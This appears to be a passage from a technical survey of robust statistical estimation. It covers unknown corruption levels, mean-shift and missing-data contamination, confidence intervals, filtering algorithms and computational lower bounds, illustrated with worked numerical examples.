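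These orders hold both for Huber contamination and for an adversary who sees the answers, and the sample mean attains all of them. Each answer counts as one vote, so changing a fraction ε of the answers moves the estimated shares by at most ε in total variation. Hellinger distance is more sensitive because it compares the square roots of shares, and a candidate's share rising from 0 to 0.01 raises its square root by 0.1. With 1,000 answers and ten candidates, false answers cause more error than random sampling once they exceed 10% of the answers for total variation, 3.2% for Euclidean distance and 1% for Hellinger distance.

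Blanc and colleagues give a more general reason why averages are safe. They proved that *statistical query* algorithms, which use the data only through approximate averages of functions of single readings, behave nearly the same against both adversaries, without any subsampling. They noted in 2022 that, to their knowledge, every algorithm with a proven guarantee against adversarial noise could be written in this form. The result doesn't cover the multiple-of-100 rule, which depends on the exact count, or the search for repeats, which depends on pairs of readings.

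Canonne and colleagues report that covariance estimation and linear regression also appear to need the same sample size against both adversaries. For Gaussian means, it is unclear whether this holds when ε is close to 1/2. The proof of the lower bound behind the effective sample size n − 2k uses a decoy that the adversary draws after seeing the uncorrupted sample, so it does not cover an oblivious adversary.

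## What is gained by knowing the adversary's budget or method?

So far the analyst has known the adversary's budget but nothing about its method. In practice, analysts often don't know what share of their data is bad but may know how the bad readings arose, for example that a few samples of the wrong cell type slipped into a sequencing run. When estimating a mean, not knowing the budget barely affects the estimate but makes its accuracy very hard to determine. Knowing the method can remove the limiting error altogether.

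### Why the data do not reveal ε

Luo and Gao (2024), in *Adaptive Robust Confidence Intervals*, give an example with the Laplace distribution, whose density p falls off exponentially on both sides of its centre. Suppose that the readings follow a Laplace curve with centre 0 and scale 1. An adversary could have produced exactly this curve from clean data with centre r by mixing in 5% of readings with density

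20p(x) − 19p(x − r)

because 0.95p(x − r) plus 5% of this density is p(x). The construction works as long as the density is never negative, which holds for r up to log(20/19), about 0.051. Even unlimited data therefore cannot distinguish a clean sample with centre 0 from a sample with centre 0.051 and 5% corruption.

Under Huber contamination, distant outliers can prove that some readings were corrupted, but the data can never rule out a larger budget. An adversary with a 5% budget can produce every distribution that one with a 1% budget can, by filling the other 4% with clean draws.

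### Estimating without ε

The median and the minimum distance estimator do not use ε, and their errors still shrink when the corruption does. Other estimators must be tuned to the corruption level. A trimmed mean, for example, keeps some outliers if it drops too few readings and loses accuracy if it drops too many. *Robust estimation algorithms don't need to know the corruption level* (Jain, Orlitsky and Ravindrakumar, 2022) gives a general method for handling an unknown ε. Suppose an algorithm takes a guess β for the corrupted fraction and guarantees an error of at most f(β) whenever β is at least the true fraction. If the guess is too low, the output may be anything. The analyst runs the algorithm for a range of guesses and draws a ball of radius f(β) around each output. Starting with the ball for the largest guess, the analyst adds the balls for smaller guesses in turn for as long as they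 all have a point in common, and then reports such a point.

The table shows an example with f(β) = 2β.

| Guess β | Output | Range within f(β) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5.2 | 4.8 to 5.6 |
| 0.1 | 5.1 | 4.9 to 5.3 |
| 0.05 | 5.0 | 4.9 to 5.1 |
| 0.025 | 6.0 | 5.95 to 6.05 |

The first three ranges share the points from 4.9 to 5.1, and the fourth contains none of them, so the analyst reports a number between 4.9 and 5.1. If the true fraction is 0.05, the truth also lies in that range, so the error is at most 0.2, or 2f(0.05). If the true fraction is 0.1, the truth lies between 4.9 and 5.3, and so does the reported number, so the error is at most 0.4, or 2f(0.1).

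The same argument works in general. The balls for all guesses at or above the true fraction contain the truth, so the analyst never stops before reaching the true fraction. The reported estimate and the truth therefore both lie in a ball of radius f(ε) and are at most 2f(ε) apart. Jain and colleagues prove that no rule that uses only the outputs can guarantee a factor below 2. In many dimensions, a common point may be hard to find, but a simpler rule that compares only distances between outputs guarantees a factor of 3. Guesses from 0.5 down to 0.001, each 10% larger than the next, take about 65 runs.

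Misjudging the corruption level may matter less in practice than in the worst case. *Robust High-Dimensional Mean Estimation With Low Data Size, an Empirical Study* (2025) fixed the true corruption at 20% and varied the assumed level from 1% to 46%. Most of the estimators performed almost identically across that range, but PGD got worse when the assumed level was too low. These simulations do not cover every adversary.

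An analyst who knows either the corrupted fraction ε or the clean standard deviation σ can guarantee an error of order σ√ε, but an analyst who knows neither cannot. Suppose that 90% of the readings are 0 and 10% are 21. The clean readings may always be 0, with a tenth of them changed by the adversary, or there may be no corruption and the clean mean is 2.1. An error of order σ√ε would be zero in both cases, because σ = 0 in the first and ε = 0 in the second, but no estimate can equal both 0 and 2.1.

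The same problem arises in estimating a density at a point. Liu and Gao show that under Huber contamination, an analyst who knows either the smoothness β or ε, but not both, loses only a logarithmic factor. An analyst who knows neither cannot guarantee an error of the form max(n^(−a), ε^b) for any positive exponents a and b, even if they depend on β.

A narrow spike in the observed density may be part of a rough clean density, or the clean density may be smooth and the adversary may have built the spike from a fraction ε of the probability. With ε = 0.001, the spike can be about 0.03 high if the rough density has smoothness 1, and about 0.5 high if it has smoothness 0.1. If there is no corruption, the estimate has to approach the top of the spike as n grows. If the adversary built the spike, the estimate has to stay within a power of ε of its base. For any such power, a rough enough density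 has a spike too tall for one estimate to meet both requirements. Liu and Gao describe a procedure that is consistent when ε and the smoothness are both unknown, but its error cannot be bounded by a power of ε plus a term that vanishes as n grows.

### Saying how accurate an estimate is

The remedy of Jain and colleagues gives the analyst an estimate whose error is at most 2f(ε) but does not reveal ε, so the analyst does not know how large the error may be. A *confidence interval* is a range, computed from the data, that contains the true value with a stated probability such as 95%. For a Gaussian mean with standard deviation 1, Luo and Gao give the 95% interval

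median ± 2.57(1.36/√n + ε)

for small ε and large n. Its length is of order 1/√n + ε, which is optimal, but the analyst must know ε to compute it. If the analyst knows only that ε is at most 0.05, the optimal length is of order

1/√(log n) + 1/√(log(1/ε))

where ε is the true fraction. This applies even to clean data. At ε = 0 the length falls only as 1/√(log n), and halving it means raising n to the fourth power, for example from 10⁴ to 10¹⁶ readings.

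The lower bound adapts the Laplace construction. For Gaussian curves, the density 20p(x) − 19p(x − r) turns negative far to the right, where the shifted curve is many times higher than the unshifted one. Luo and Gao therefore cut off the shifted curve at a distance t from its centre, chosen so that a sample of n readings rarely includes any beyond it. The density then stays positive as long as r is at most about 0.051/t, and t grows only like √(2 log n).

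Suppose t is chosen so that the total variation distance between the corrupted sample and a clean sample with mean 0 is at most 0.05. A confidence interval that contains r in 95% of corrupted samples then contains r in at least 90% of clean ones. The same holds for −r, so in at least 80% of clean samples the interval contains both r and −r and is therefore at least 2r long.

| Readings | Textbook interval for clean data | Lower bound if up to 5% may be corrupt | Median interval with ε set to 0.05 |
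|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁶ | 0.0039 | 0.019 | 0.264 |
| 10⁸ | 0.00039 | 0.017 | 0.258 |
| 10¹² | 0.0000039 | 0.014 | 0.257 |

Even if all of a million readings are clean, allowing for the possibility of 5% corruption makes a valid interval about five times as long as the textbook one. With a hundred million clean readings, it is more than 40 times as long.

Luo and Gao also construct an interval that attains the optimal order. For each distance t in a range, it uses the 2(1 − Φ(t)) quantile of the readings. At least 95% of the readings are clean, and they include enough low values to keep this quantile below μ − t + 2/t, where μ is the true mean. So μ is at least the quantile plus t − 2/t. An adversary who adds very low readings weakens this bound but does not make it false. Upper quantiles bound μ from above in the same way, and the interval uses the tightest bound on each side.

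The guarantee is weak at realistic sample sizes. For a million clean readings, it bounds the interval's length by 1.3, while the median interval with ε set to 0.05 is 0.264 long. The guaranteed length falls below that of the median interval only after about 10¹⁰⁰ readings, so the result is mainly of theoretical interest.

When ε is unknown, any valid interval for Laplace data must usually be at least 0.10 long, even with unlimited clean data, because the corrupted and clean samples can have exactly the same distribution. When ε is known, the Laplace and Gaussian interval lengths have the same order. The difference under unknown ε comes from the tails. A shifted Gaussian curve can be detected far from the centre, but a shifted Laplace curve is never more than a constant factor higher than the unshifted one.

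*Adaptive Robust Confidence Sets in High Dimensions* (Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues, 2026) extends the Gaussian result to d dimensions by replacing the interval with a region that contains the mean. It shows that the region's optimal diameter is of order 1/√(log(n/d)) + 1/√(log(1/ε)).

### Outliers that are shifted copies of the clean data

Suppose now that the analyst knows something about the adversary's method. In *mean-shift contamination*, every reading is a true value plus Gaussian noise drawn from the same distribution. Most readings share the true value θ, and the others may have any true value. The sampling distribution is therefore a mixture of bell curves of equal width, in which the curve centred at θ has weight at least 1 − ε.

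This restriction lets the analyst find θ exactly from unlimited data when ε is below 1/2. The method uses the *characteristic function*, the average of e^(iωX) over readings X at each frequency ω. Each reading is a true value plus independent noise, so the characteristic function of the readings is the product of those of the true values and the noise. For noise with standard deviation 1, the noise factor is e^(−ω²/2). Dividing by it gives the characteristic function of the true values, which determines their distribution. θ is the only point with weight more than one half in that distribution.

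With finite data, dividing by e^(−ω²/2) also multiplies the sampling error, which is about 1/√n, by e^(ω²/2). The analyst can therefore use only frequencies up to about √(log n). Separating two candidate values a distance δ apart requires a frequency of about π/δ, so the smallest distance the analyst can resolve shrinks only like 1/√(log n).

*Optimal estimation of the null distribution in large-scale inference* gives the minimax rate. If k of the n readings have shifted true values, the squared error is of order

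- 1/n for k up to √n,
- (k/n)²/log(ek²/n) for k between √n and n/4,
- 1/log(e(n − 2k)²/n) for k between n/4 and n/2 − √n.

When a tenth of the readings are shifted (k = n/10), the squared error is of order 0.0018 for 10,000 readings and 0.0007 for a hundred million. Under Huber contamination, it remains of order 0.01. The error goes to zero whenever the clean readings outnumber the shifted ones by much more than √n, which for a million readings means a margin well above 1,000.

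For each candidate value μ, the estimator removes the noise, shifts the readings by μ and subtracts 1 − ε, which the clean readings should contribute. If μ = θ, the remainder comes only from the shifted readings and its size is at most ε at every frequency. For a wrong μ, the remainder exceeds ε at some frequency. The estimator picks the μ that comes closest to keeping the remainder within ε at every frequency. An analyst who doesn't know k can run the estimator for several values of k and combine the results much as Jain and colleagues do, without worsening the rate.

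In d dimensions, estimating the mean direction by direction also works here, but takes time exponential in d. *Efficient Multivariate Robust Mean Estimation Under Mean-Shift Contamination* (Diakonikolas, Iakovidis and colleagues, 2025) gave the first algorithm whose running time is polynomial in n and d. The algorithm finds a low-dimensional subspace that contains nearly all of the mean, then searches only there. It does not require the corrupted fraction as an input, and it needs about d/δ² + 2^(C/δ²) readings, for some constant C, to reach error δ.

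For other kinds of noise, the difficulty depends on how large their characteristic functions remain at high frequencies, according to *Sample Complexity Bounds for Robust Mean Estimation with Mean-Shift Contamination* (Diakonikolas, Iakovidis and colleagues, 2026). The Laplace distribution has a sharp peak, so its characteristic function falls slowly, and about dε²/δ⁴ readings are enough, up to logarithmic factors. For ε = 0.1, δ = 0.01 and d = 1 that is a million, whereas Gaussian noise requires a number exponential in (ε/δ)² = 100. If the characteristic function is zero beyond some frequency, no sample size allows arbitrary accuracy. Estimation under mean shifts is therefore easier with Laplace data than with Gaussian data, although confidence intervals under Huber contamination are harder.

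### Confidence intervals for shifted copies

Even when the outliers are shifted copies, the analyst pays for not knowing ε. Wang, Chai and Gao (2026), in *Adaptive Confidence Intervals in Efron's Gaussian Two-Groups Model*, show that the optimal interval then has a length of order

n^(−1/4) + √ε/√(max(1, log(enε²)))

for noise with standard deviation 1. The table compares the orders for clean data.

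| Readings | ε known to be 0 | ε unknown, shifted copies | ε unknown, Huber contamination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁴ | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.33 |
| 10⁸ | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.23 |

The power n^(−1/4) arises because clean data with mean 0 look much like a mixture in which 95% of the readings have true value r and 5% have true value −19r. The mixture also has mean 0, but its variance is 19r² larger. For r = 0.02 the increase is 0.0076, while the variance of a clean sample of 10,000 readings varies by about 0.014 by chance. The analyst can detect the mixture only when r² exceeds a constant multiple of 1/√n, which means r must exceed a constant multiple of n^(−1/4).

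If the analyst doesn't know the noise variance either, the extra variance could be noise, and the interval's length is at least of order n^(−1/8). Under Huber contamination, the interval doesn't shrink as n grows if the variance is unknown.

### Contamination with a smooth density

For estimating a density's height at one point, the useful restriction is that the contaminating density is smooth, as in Liu and Gao's earlier result. If the contaminating density's height at that point is at most m, the squared error contains a term ε² min(1, m)² from corruption at the point itself. If m = 0, this term vanishes, and so does the limiting error, because a smooth density that is zero at the point is also small nearby.

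In this case the analyst has to know ε. If the contaminating density is zero at the point, the observed height is 1 − ε times the clean height, so an observed height of 0.36 means a clean height of 0.36 if there is no corruption and 0.40 if ε = 0.1. Liu and Gao show that when ε is unknown, the corruption term at the point rises to ε², whatever the value of m. For 100,000 readings, ε = 0.1 and smoothness 2 for both densities, the squared error is of order 0.0001 if ε is known and 0.01 if it is not.

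### Values that are missing because of their size

People with high incomes may be less likely to answer an income survey, in which case the answers received are genuine but not representative. *Estimation beyond Missing (Completely) at Random* (2024) treats such missing values as a form of contamination. In its model, which *Adaptive confidence intervals with missing data* (Ma, Verchand and colleagues, 2026) also uses, a fraction 1 − ε of the values have a fixed probability q of being recorded, whatever their size. For the remaining fraction ε, the probability may depend on the value in any way.

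The adversary can hide values but cannot invent them, so if p is the clean density, the density of recorded values at each point x lies between q(1 − ε)p(x) and (q(1 − ε) + ε)p(x). For q = 0.8 and ε = 0.2, these bounds are 0.64p(x) and 0.84p(x), which differ by a factor of 1.31.

For Gaussian data, this is enough to find the mean exactly from unlimited data. The ratio between two Gaussian densities with different means grows without limit in the tails, so no recorded density can stay within a factor of 1.31 of both. With n readings, the analyst sees the tails only out to about √(2 log n) standard deviations. If the means are δ standard deviations apart, the ratio is e^(δx) at x standard deviations from their midpoint, so the analyst can fail to tell them apart when δ is below about log(1.31)/√(2 log n). That is 0.06 for 10,000 readings and 0.045 for a hundred million. The error shrinks to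 zero slowly as n grows, as it does with shifted copies.

Knowing only how fast the tails fall is not enough to make the limiting error vanish. *Estimation beyond Missing (Completely) at Random* proves this with two clean distributions that produce the same records. The process hides as many low values as it can from the first, and as many high values as it can from the second, where high values are more common. If the first distribution is exponential with mean 1, then for q = 0.8 and ε = 0.2 the second has mean 1.20, so any estimate is off by at least 0.10 in one of the two cases.

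Ma and colleagues construct confidence intervals for this model that adapt to an unknown ε and whose length is of optimal order, for Gaussian data and for broader classes with restricted tails or symmetry.

A similar restriction helps in regression. If the adversary corrupts only the noise in the responses, the error can vanish as the sample grows. If it also corrupts the predictors, *Confidence Intervals for Linear Models with Arbitrary Noise Contamination* (2025) gives the optimal rate as √(d/n) + ε, so an error of order ε remains however large the sample.

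### Natural errors and deliberate attacks

An attacker who plants fake readings has no reason to follow these restrictions, whether by adding the instrument's noise to the readings or by avoiding the one point where the analyst measures a density. The analyst may also not notice that the restrictions have been broken. In Luo and Gao's construction, the attacker replaces 5% of a million Gaussian readings so that the whole sample looks like clean data with a mean 0.0096 away from the true one. The textbook margin of error for a clean sample of this size is 0.002. An estimator designed for shifted copies would accept the altered sample, because clean data fit its model perfectly.

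Wang and colleagues defend restricting the adversary to shifts by dividing data collection into sourcing, in which someone gathers the objects to study, and measurement, in which an instrument adds random error. In a well-run laboratory, the wrong cells may get into the sample, but the same machine sequences every cell. Similarly, an unsuitable person may take part in a survey, but trained staff evaluate every response. If only sourcing goes wrong, the bad data points come from shifted copies of the clean distribution. An analyst who sees only the final data and knows nothing about either stage has to assume Huber contamination.

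The analyst must choose which adversary to assume before looking at the data. Wang and colleagues prove that an interval valid against every Huber adversary cannot be as short as one designed for shifted copies, even when the outliers really are shifted copies. Only knowledge of how the data arose can justify the shorter interval.

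## Can a fast algorithm reach the smallest possible error?

The Tukey median attains the optimal order of error for a Gaussian mean in any number of dimensions. According to Pittas and Pensia, a multivariate trimmed mean is optimal whether the adversary replaces samples, shifts them or does both. Neither estimator is practical to compute beyond a few dimensions, because both require examining the data in every direction.

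Computing the Tukey median requires the depth of each point, and calculating a point's depth directly means checking every way a plane through it can divide the data. For 1,000 readings, there are 2,000 ways in two dimensions and about 5 × 10²¹ in ten. Faster algorithms skip much of this work, but the problem is NP-hard, so nobody expects one whose running time grows only polynomially with the dimension d.

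The multivariate trimmed mean has to agree with one-dimensional trimmed means along a set of directions. If every possible direction is within 30 degrees of one in the set, the multivariate trimmed mean's error is at most about 2.3 times the largest one-dimensional error. In 100 dimensions, such a set has at least 2¹⁰⁰ directions, or about 10³⁰.

The median of each coordinate is fast to compute, but its error can be larger than the smallest possible error by a factor of √d. If an adversary adds 5% outliers with a very large value in every coordinate, each median is off by 0.066 and the total error in 10,000 dimensions is 6.6.

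Discarding points that lie far from the rest doesn't solve the problem either. A typical draw from a 10,000-dimensional Gaussian with variance 1 in every direction lies about 100 from the mean. If the adversary puts 5% of the sample at a single point 100 from the mean, the outliers shift the sample mean by 5, even though they are no farther out than the clean points. Projected onto the line from the mean to the outliers, however, most clean points lie within 2 of the mean while the outliers lie at 100, so an analyst who looked along that line would spot them immediately.

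### Filtering

The filter that Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues published in 2016 uses the covariance matrix to find such lines. In the example, the outliers raise the variance along the line from 1 to about 476. This makes the line the direction of largest variance, which a computer can find quickly. For clean data with variance 1 in every direction, the filter works as follows.

1. Compute the mean and the covariance matrix of the remaining points.
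2. Find the direction in which the variance is largest.
3. If that variance is close enough to 1, stop and report the mean.
4. Otherwise, score each point by its squared distance from the mean along that direction, remove some of the points with the highest scores and return to step 1.

A common rule for step 4 removes each high-scoring point with probability proportional to its score. When the variance is well above 1, the outliers must account for most of the excess, so their scores make up most of the total. Each round therefore removes more outliers than good points on average. The rule always removes the point with the highest score, so the filter needs at most n rounds.

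Suppose 94% of the points follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1 in every direction, and the sample is so large that sampling error is negligible. The adversary adds three groups of outliers, each 2% of the total, at distances 10, 5 and 2 from the mean along three different axes. The filter stops when the largest variance in any direction is below 1.17, which is 1 + ε log(1/ε) for ε = 0.06.

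| Remaining outliers | Largest variance | Error of the mean | Guaranteed bound on the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| At 10, 5 and 2 | 2.90 | 0.227 | 0.354 |
| At 5 and 2 | 1.46 | 0.110 | 0.182 |
| At 2 | 1.06 | 0.042 | 0.088 |

The filter removes the group at 10 in the first round and the group at 5 in the second. It never removes the group at 2, which barely raises the variance, but outliers like that can't move the mean far.

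### Why a small variance certifies the mean

Suppose that at most a fraction ε of the remaining points are bad, and let b be the distance between their mean and the mean of the clean points. The bad points shift the overall mean by at most εb. They also add variance along the line joining the two means, by an amount that grows with b². The analyst cannot observe b, but can bound it by measuring the variance.

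The argument requires that the remaining clean points behave well whichever of them the adversary or the filter has deleted. Pittas and Pensia use a condition for this called *stability*. A sample is stable with parameters ε and δ if every subset containing at least a fraction 1 − ε of its points satisfies two conditions:

- its mean is within δ of the true mean,
- its variance in every direction is within δ²/ε of 1.

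The condition on the mean is essentially resilience. The condition on the variance is what makes the fast algorithm work. If the largest variance of the remaining points is 1 + λ, the pull of the bad points satisfies

(εb)² ≤ (ελ + ε² + δ²)/(1 − ε)

and the total error is at most εb + δ. The filter can reach a λ of order δ²/ε, which makes the total error of order δ. The last column of the table is this bound with δ = 0, because the adversary in the example deletes nothing and the clean sample is ideal.

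For bounded covariance, and for sub-Gaussian data with identity covariance, δ has the same order as the limiting error, so the filter reaches that error up to a constant factor. For a Gaussian, the limiting error is of order ε, but the filter guarantees only ε√(log(1/ε)).

### An attack that leaves the variance at 1

The gap for Gaussian data arises because the adversary can delete readings as well as add them. Suppose the clean data along some direction are normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and ε = 0.05. The adversary removes the lowest 5% of the readings, which raises the mean and lowers the variance. It then puts 5% of the readings at 2.31, which raises the mean further and restores the variance to exactly 1. The sample mean is now 0.219, but the filter removes nothing. The median is off by only 0.126, which is the limiting error. At ε = 0.001, the same attack moves the sample mean by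 0.0068, compared with a limiting error of 0.0025. The ratio of the two errors grows like √(log(1/ε)) as ε shrinks, from 1.7 to 2.7 in these two cases.

An adversary who can only add points cannot move the mean far while keeping the variance at 1. Outliers at distance t keep the total variance at 1 only if t is close to 1, so outliers making up 5% of the data move the mean by about 0.05. Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart (2016) report in *Statistical Query Lower Bounds for Robust Estimation of High-Dimensional Gaussians* that a polynomial-time algorithm reaches an error of order ε under this kind of corruption, called Huber contamination.

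An analyst who knew the direction of the attack could take the median along it. In high dimensions, there are very many possible directions, and the variance no longer singles out the right one. The attack changes the average cube of the readings, so the analyst could look at third moments. But a more careful adversary can match those too, and each further moment adds computation to the search. In 100 dimensions, the mean has 100 entries, the covariance matrix 10,000, the table of third moments a million, and the table of fourth moments a hundred million.

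### Evidence that speed costs accuracy

Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart turned this idea into a theorem about statistical query algorithms, which use the data only through approximate averages. They build a one-dimensional distribution that matches the first m moments of a Gaussian but has a shifted centre. They hide it in one direction of d-dimensional space, with an exactly Gaussian distribution in every perpendicular direction.

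An algorithm that tests the wrong direction detects almost no deviation from a normal distribution. In 100 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.1. If the hidden distribution matches three moments of a normal distribution, its deviation along such a direction shrinks to about 0.1⁴, or 0.0001, of its original size. High-dimensional spaces also contain exponentially many nearly perpendicular directions, so one query can rule out only a few of them. The algorithm therefore needs either exponentially many queries or queries so precise that estimating one from data would take roughly d^(m+1) samples, where d is the dimension and m is the number of matched moments.

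The number of moments the adversary can match grows as ε shrinks. As a result, any statistical query algorithm with an error of order ε needs a running time of at least

d^(c(log(1/ε))^(1/4))

for some constant c. The exponent grows without limit as ε falls, so no such algorithm is polynomial in both d and 1/ε. The same theorem shows that the filter's ε√(log(1/ε)) is the best order that polynomial-time algorithms of this kind can guarantee. The paper also gives a slower algorithm that does reach order ε, with a running time of about d^(C√(log(1/ε))) for some constant C. It works like the filter but examines higher moments.

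Despite these results, the slower algorithm reaches an error of order ε in time polynomial in d for any fixed ε, although the power of d may be too high for practical use. The possible gain in accuracy is also modest, because the factor √(log(1/ε)) is 1.5 at ε = 0.1 and 2.6 at ε = 0.001.

The bounds need no unproven assumption such as P ≠ NP, but they apply only to statistical query algorithms. Nearly all known robust estimators are of this kind, so researchers treat the bounds as strong evidence. However, lattice-based algorithms have solved a noise-free clustering problem that similar bounds had suggested was hard. The bounds also don't determine how much data is necessary, since an exponential-time search reaches error of order ε with about d/ε² readings.

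Later papers studied the same hidden-direction problem for other kinds of algorithms. *Sum-of-squares lower bounds for Non-Gaussian Component Analysis* (2024) covers sum-of-squares methods, a powerful family based on convex optimisation. *PTF Testing Lower Bounds for Non-Gaussian Component Analysis* (2025) covers tests that compare a polynomial of the data with a threshold. Each extension makes it less likely that the gap is an artefact of the statistical query model.

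A fast algorithm can also match the accuracy of a slow one but need more readings. Suppose that at most s of the d coordinates of a Gaussian mean are nonzero and the analyst wants a fixed accuracy under corruption. An exhaustive search needs on the order of s log d readings, but the known fast algorithms need about s² log d. For s = 30 and d = 10,000, that is roughly 280 versus 8,300 readings, up to constants. Diakonikolas and colleagues show that statistical query algorithms cannot do much better than s². They find a similar gap for estimating a covariance matrix to within a factor of two. This takes on the order of d readings with unlimited computing time, but fast algorithms need nearly d². Both gaps exist even under Huber contamination.

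Restricting the adversary may help only an analyst with unlimited computing time. In a linear regression with noise of standard deviation σ, an adversary who corrupts only the responses does less damage than one who also corrupts the predictors. *Robust Regression with Adaptive Contamination in Response* (2026) shows that the best estimator exploits this by searching over all one-dimensional projections of the predictors. However, any statistical query algorithm that improves on an error of order σε needs exponentially many queries or at least one exponentially precise query. *High-Dimensional Gaussian Mean Estimation under Realizable Contamination* (2026) finds evidence of a gap when the adversary can only hide values, as in the income survey. The evidence suggests that either the sample or the running time must then be very large. The paper also gives an algorithm whose trade-off between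 sample size and running time nearly matches the paper's lower bound.

### Replaced samples and small shifts together

Real data may contain both a few outliers and many slightly miscalibrated values. *Robust Distribution Learning with Local and Global Adversarial Corruptions* (Nietert, Goldfeld and Shafiee, 2024) studies an adversary who may replace a fraction ε of the sample and move the other points by an average distance of at most ρ.

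Methods designed for one kind of corruption can fail when both occur. The sample mean handles small shifts optimally, but a single extreme value can make it badly wrong. The filter handles extreme values, but it relies on the clean points having a variance near 1, and shifts that are small on average can raise the variance far above that. Pittas and Pensia give an example in which the adversary moves two points, each by ρn/2, in opposite directions. For n = 10,000 and ρ = 0.1, each point moves by 500. The average move over all points is only 0.1, but the variance along the line of movement rises by 50.

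The remedy is to count the fraction ε of points that moved furthest as outliers. None of the other points can have moved by more than ρ/ε, because otherwise the average move would exceed ρ. Their average squared move is therefore at most about (ρ/ε) × ρ = ρ²/ε. In the certificate above, extra variance λ contributes √(ελ) to the error, which equals ρ when λ = ρ²/ε.

Nietert and colleagues used this idea to estimate the mean in polynomial time with error of order √ε + ρ, plus sampling error, when the clean data have bounded covariance. This order is optimal for that class of distributions. For Gaussian data, an estimator with unlimited computing time can reach order ε + ρ. Nietert and colleagues asked whether a fast algorithm could come within logarithmic factors of that error, and said they suspected a computational obstacle.

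Pittas and Pensia showed that there is no such obstacle. Any algorithm that relies only on stability, including the filter, has an error of order δ + ρ under combined corruption if the analyst raises the algorithm's assumed δ to a multiple of δ + ρ. Some versions don't even need that parameter, so the analyst need not know which kind of corruption is present. For sub-Gaussian data with identity covariance, the error is of order

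ε√(log(1/ε)) + ρ + √(d/n)

With ε = 0.01, ρ = 0.02 and unlimited data, this is about 0.04, whereas √ε + ρ is 0.12. Small shifts thus add only the unavoidable ρ to the error. The factor √(log(1/ε)) that separates fast algorithms from the best possible estimator for Gaussian data is present with or without shifts.

Pittas and Pensia's result also holds against a stronger adversary, because they limit only the average movement along each single direction, whereas Nietert and colleagues limit the average length of the moves. If the adversary adds independent normal noise with standard deviation 0.01 to each of 10,000 coordinates, every point moves by about 1, but its average movement along any one direction is only 0.008. This attack requires ρ = 1 under the length limit and ρ = 0.008 under the directional limit, so the ρ term in the newer guarantee is more than a hundred times smaller.

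Setting aside the points that moved furthest is harder against this adversary, because those points may differ from one direction to another. The filter needs one large set of points that works for all directions. Pittas and Pensia treat the choice as a game in which one player assigns weights to the points and the other picks a direction, or a blend of directions, to make the weighted squared moves large. By the minimax theorem, the value of this game does not depend on who chooses first, so if the first player has a good answer to every choice of the second, some single set of weights is good against all of them. The remaining step is to show that blends of directions are worse than single ones by at most a constant factor.

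### Learning the whole distribution

Sometimes the analyst wants to estimate the whole clean distribution, for instance to train a model that generates similar data. A natural loss is the Wasserstein distance of order 1 between the estimated and the clean distribution. If the adversary can only make small shifts, the problem is easy because the corrupted sample is already within ρ of the clean one, so the analyst can report it unchanged.

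Replaced samples cause more error here than they do for the mean. Nietert, Cummings and Goldfeld (2023), in *Robust Estimation under the Wasserstein Distance*, derive the limiting error for several classes. The table compares it with the error for the mean at d = 100 and ε = 0.01, ignoring constants.

| Assumption | Mean | Whole distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded covariance | √ε = 0.1 | √(dε) = 1 |
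| Sub-Gaussian | ε√(log(1/ε)) = 0.02 | ε√(d + log(1/ε)) = 0.10 |

The error depends on the dimension because the loss now includes the whole distance that misplaced mass has to travel. Under bounded covariance, 1% of the clean points may lie 100 from the centre, spread over all directions. They barely affect the mean, but an adversary who moves them to the centre changes the distribution by a distance of 0.01 × 100 = 1.

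A minimum distance estimator attains these errors. It uses a version of Wasserstein distance that ignores a fraction ε of the mass of each distribution, so that outliers don't count. The paper shows that this distance has a dual form like the one behind Wasserstein GANs, except that it subtracts a penalty, ε times the range of the critic's scores, from the gap in average scores. The penalty removes any benefit from giving extreme scores to a small group of outliers, and adding it requires only a small change to existing training code. As with Liu and Loh's GAN, the guarantee requires that training find the best generator and critic.

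With finite data in high dimensions, sampling error is the larger problem, because the Wasserstein distance between a sample and its source shrinks slowly as the sample grows. The 2024 work on combined corruption therefore has a weaker goal, which is an estimate that is accurate after projection onto any k dimensions. The case k = 1 is about as hard as estimating the mean, and k = d is the full problem. The error is of order √(kε) + ρ plus a sampling term that shrinks like n^(−1/max(k,2)), and the same estimate meets this bound for every k.

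The algorithm behind this result filters in several directions together, because outliers can distort many directions slightly and still cause a large total error. It adds up the excess variance over all directions in which the variance is too large, and scores each point by its squared distance from the mean within the space those directions span. The published algorithm uses constants that suit the proof. With ε = 0.05 and ρ = 0, it would not react to a single cluster of outliers until the cluster was about 100,000 standard deviations away, so any practical version needs much smaller constants.

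Pittas and Pensia improve the error to order δ√k + ρ. For sub-Gaussian data, this replaces √ε with ε√(log(1/ε)). They also allow a stronger adversary, whose shifts need only be small on average in every k-dimensional projection.

### Removing the points that distort the distribution most

All of these filters require knowing what variance to expect from the clean data. Real datasets rarely have the same variance in every direction, so the direction of largest variance may simply be one in which the clean data vary a lot. *Wasserstein Filtering* (Xu, Chen and Huang, 2026) proposes a method that does not require knowing this variance. Given ε, it discards the fraction ε of points whose removal changes the sample most, measured by the Wasserstein distance between the full sample and the remaining points.

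Finding the best set to discard is NP-hard, so the paper gives three approximations. SinkMarg removes one point at a time, measures the change and discards the points with the largest effect. SinkWF weights every point and adjusts the weights together by gradient steps, using a smoothed Wasserstein distance that requires the distances between all pairs of points. SlicedWF replaces this distance with an average over random one-dimensional projections, which saves memory but loses accuracy in high dimensions.

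For bounded covariance, Xu and colleagues prove that the ideal version of the method attains the optimal order, but only against a restricted adversary. Outliers must either lie near the clean data, where they could be mistaken for slightly shifted clean points, or be so far away that the method is certain to discard them. The second condition assumes much of what one would want to prove. In the paper's example, where the clean data lie in a unit cube, the distance to the far outliers must grow in proportion to n√d. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee against an adversary who may put its 5% anywhere. It also applies to the exact minimiser, which the three algorithms do not compute.

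The experiments measure how well each method ranks outliers above clean points, where a score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. In one test, the clean data form two concentric circles with a tight cluster of outliers between them. With 15% outliers, SinkWF scores 0.99 and an ordinary variance-based filter scores 0.38. The ordinary filter detects points far from the centre, and these outliers are closer in than much of the clean data. When the cluster lies well outside the circles, both methods score 1.00.

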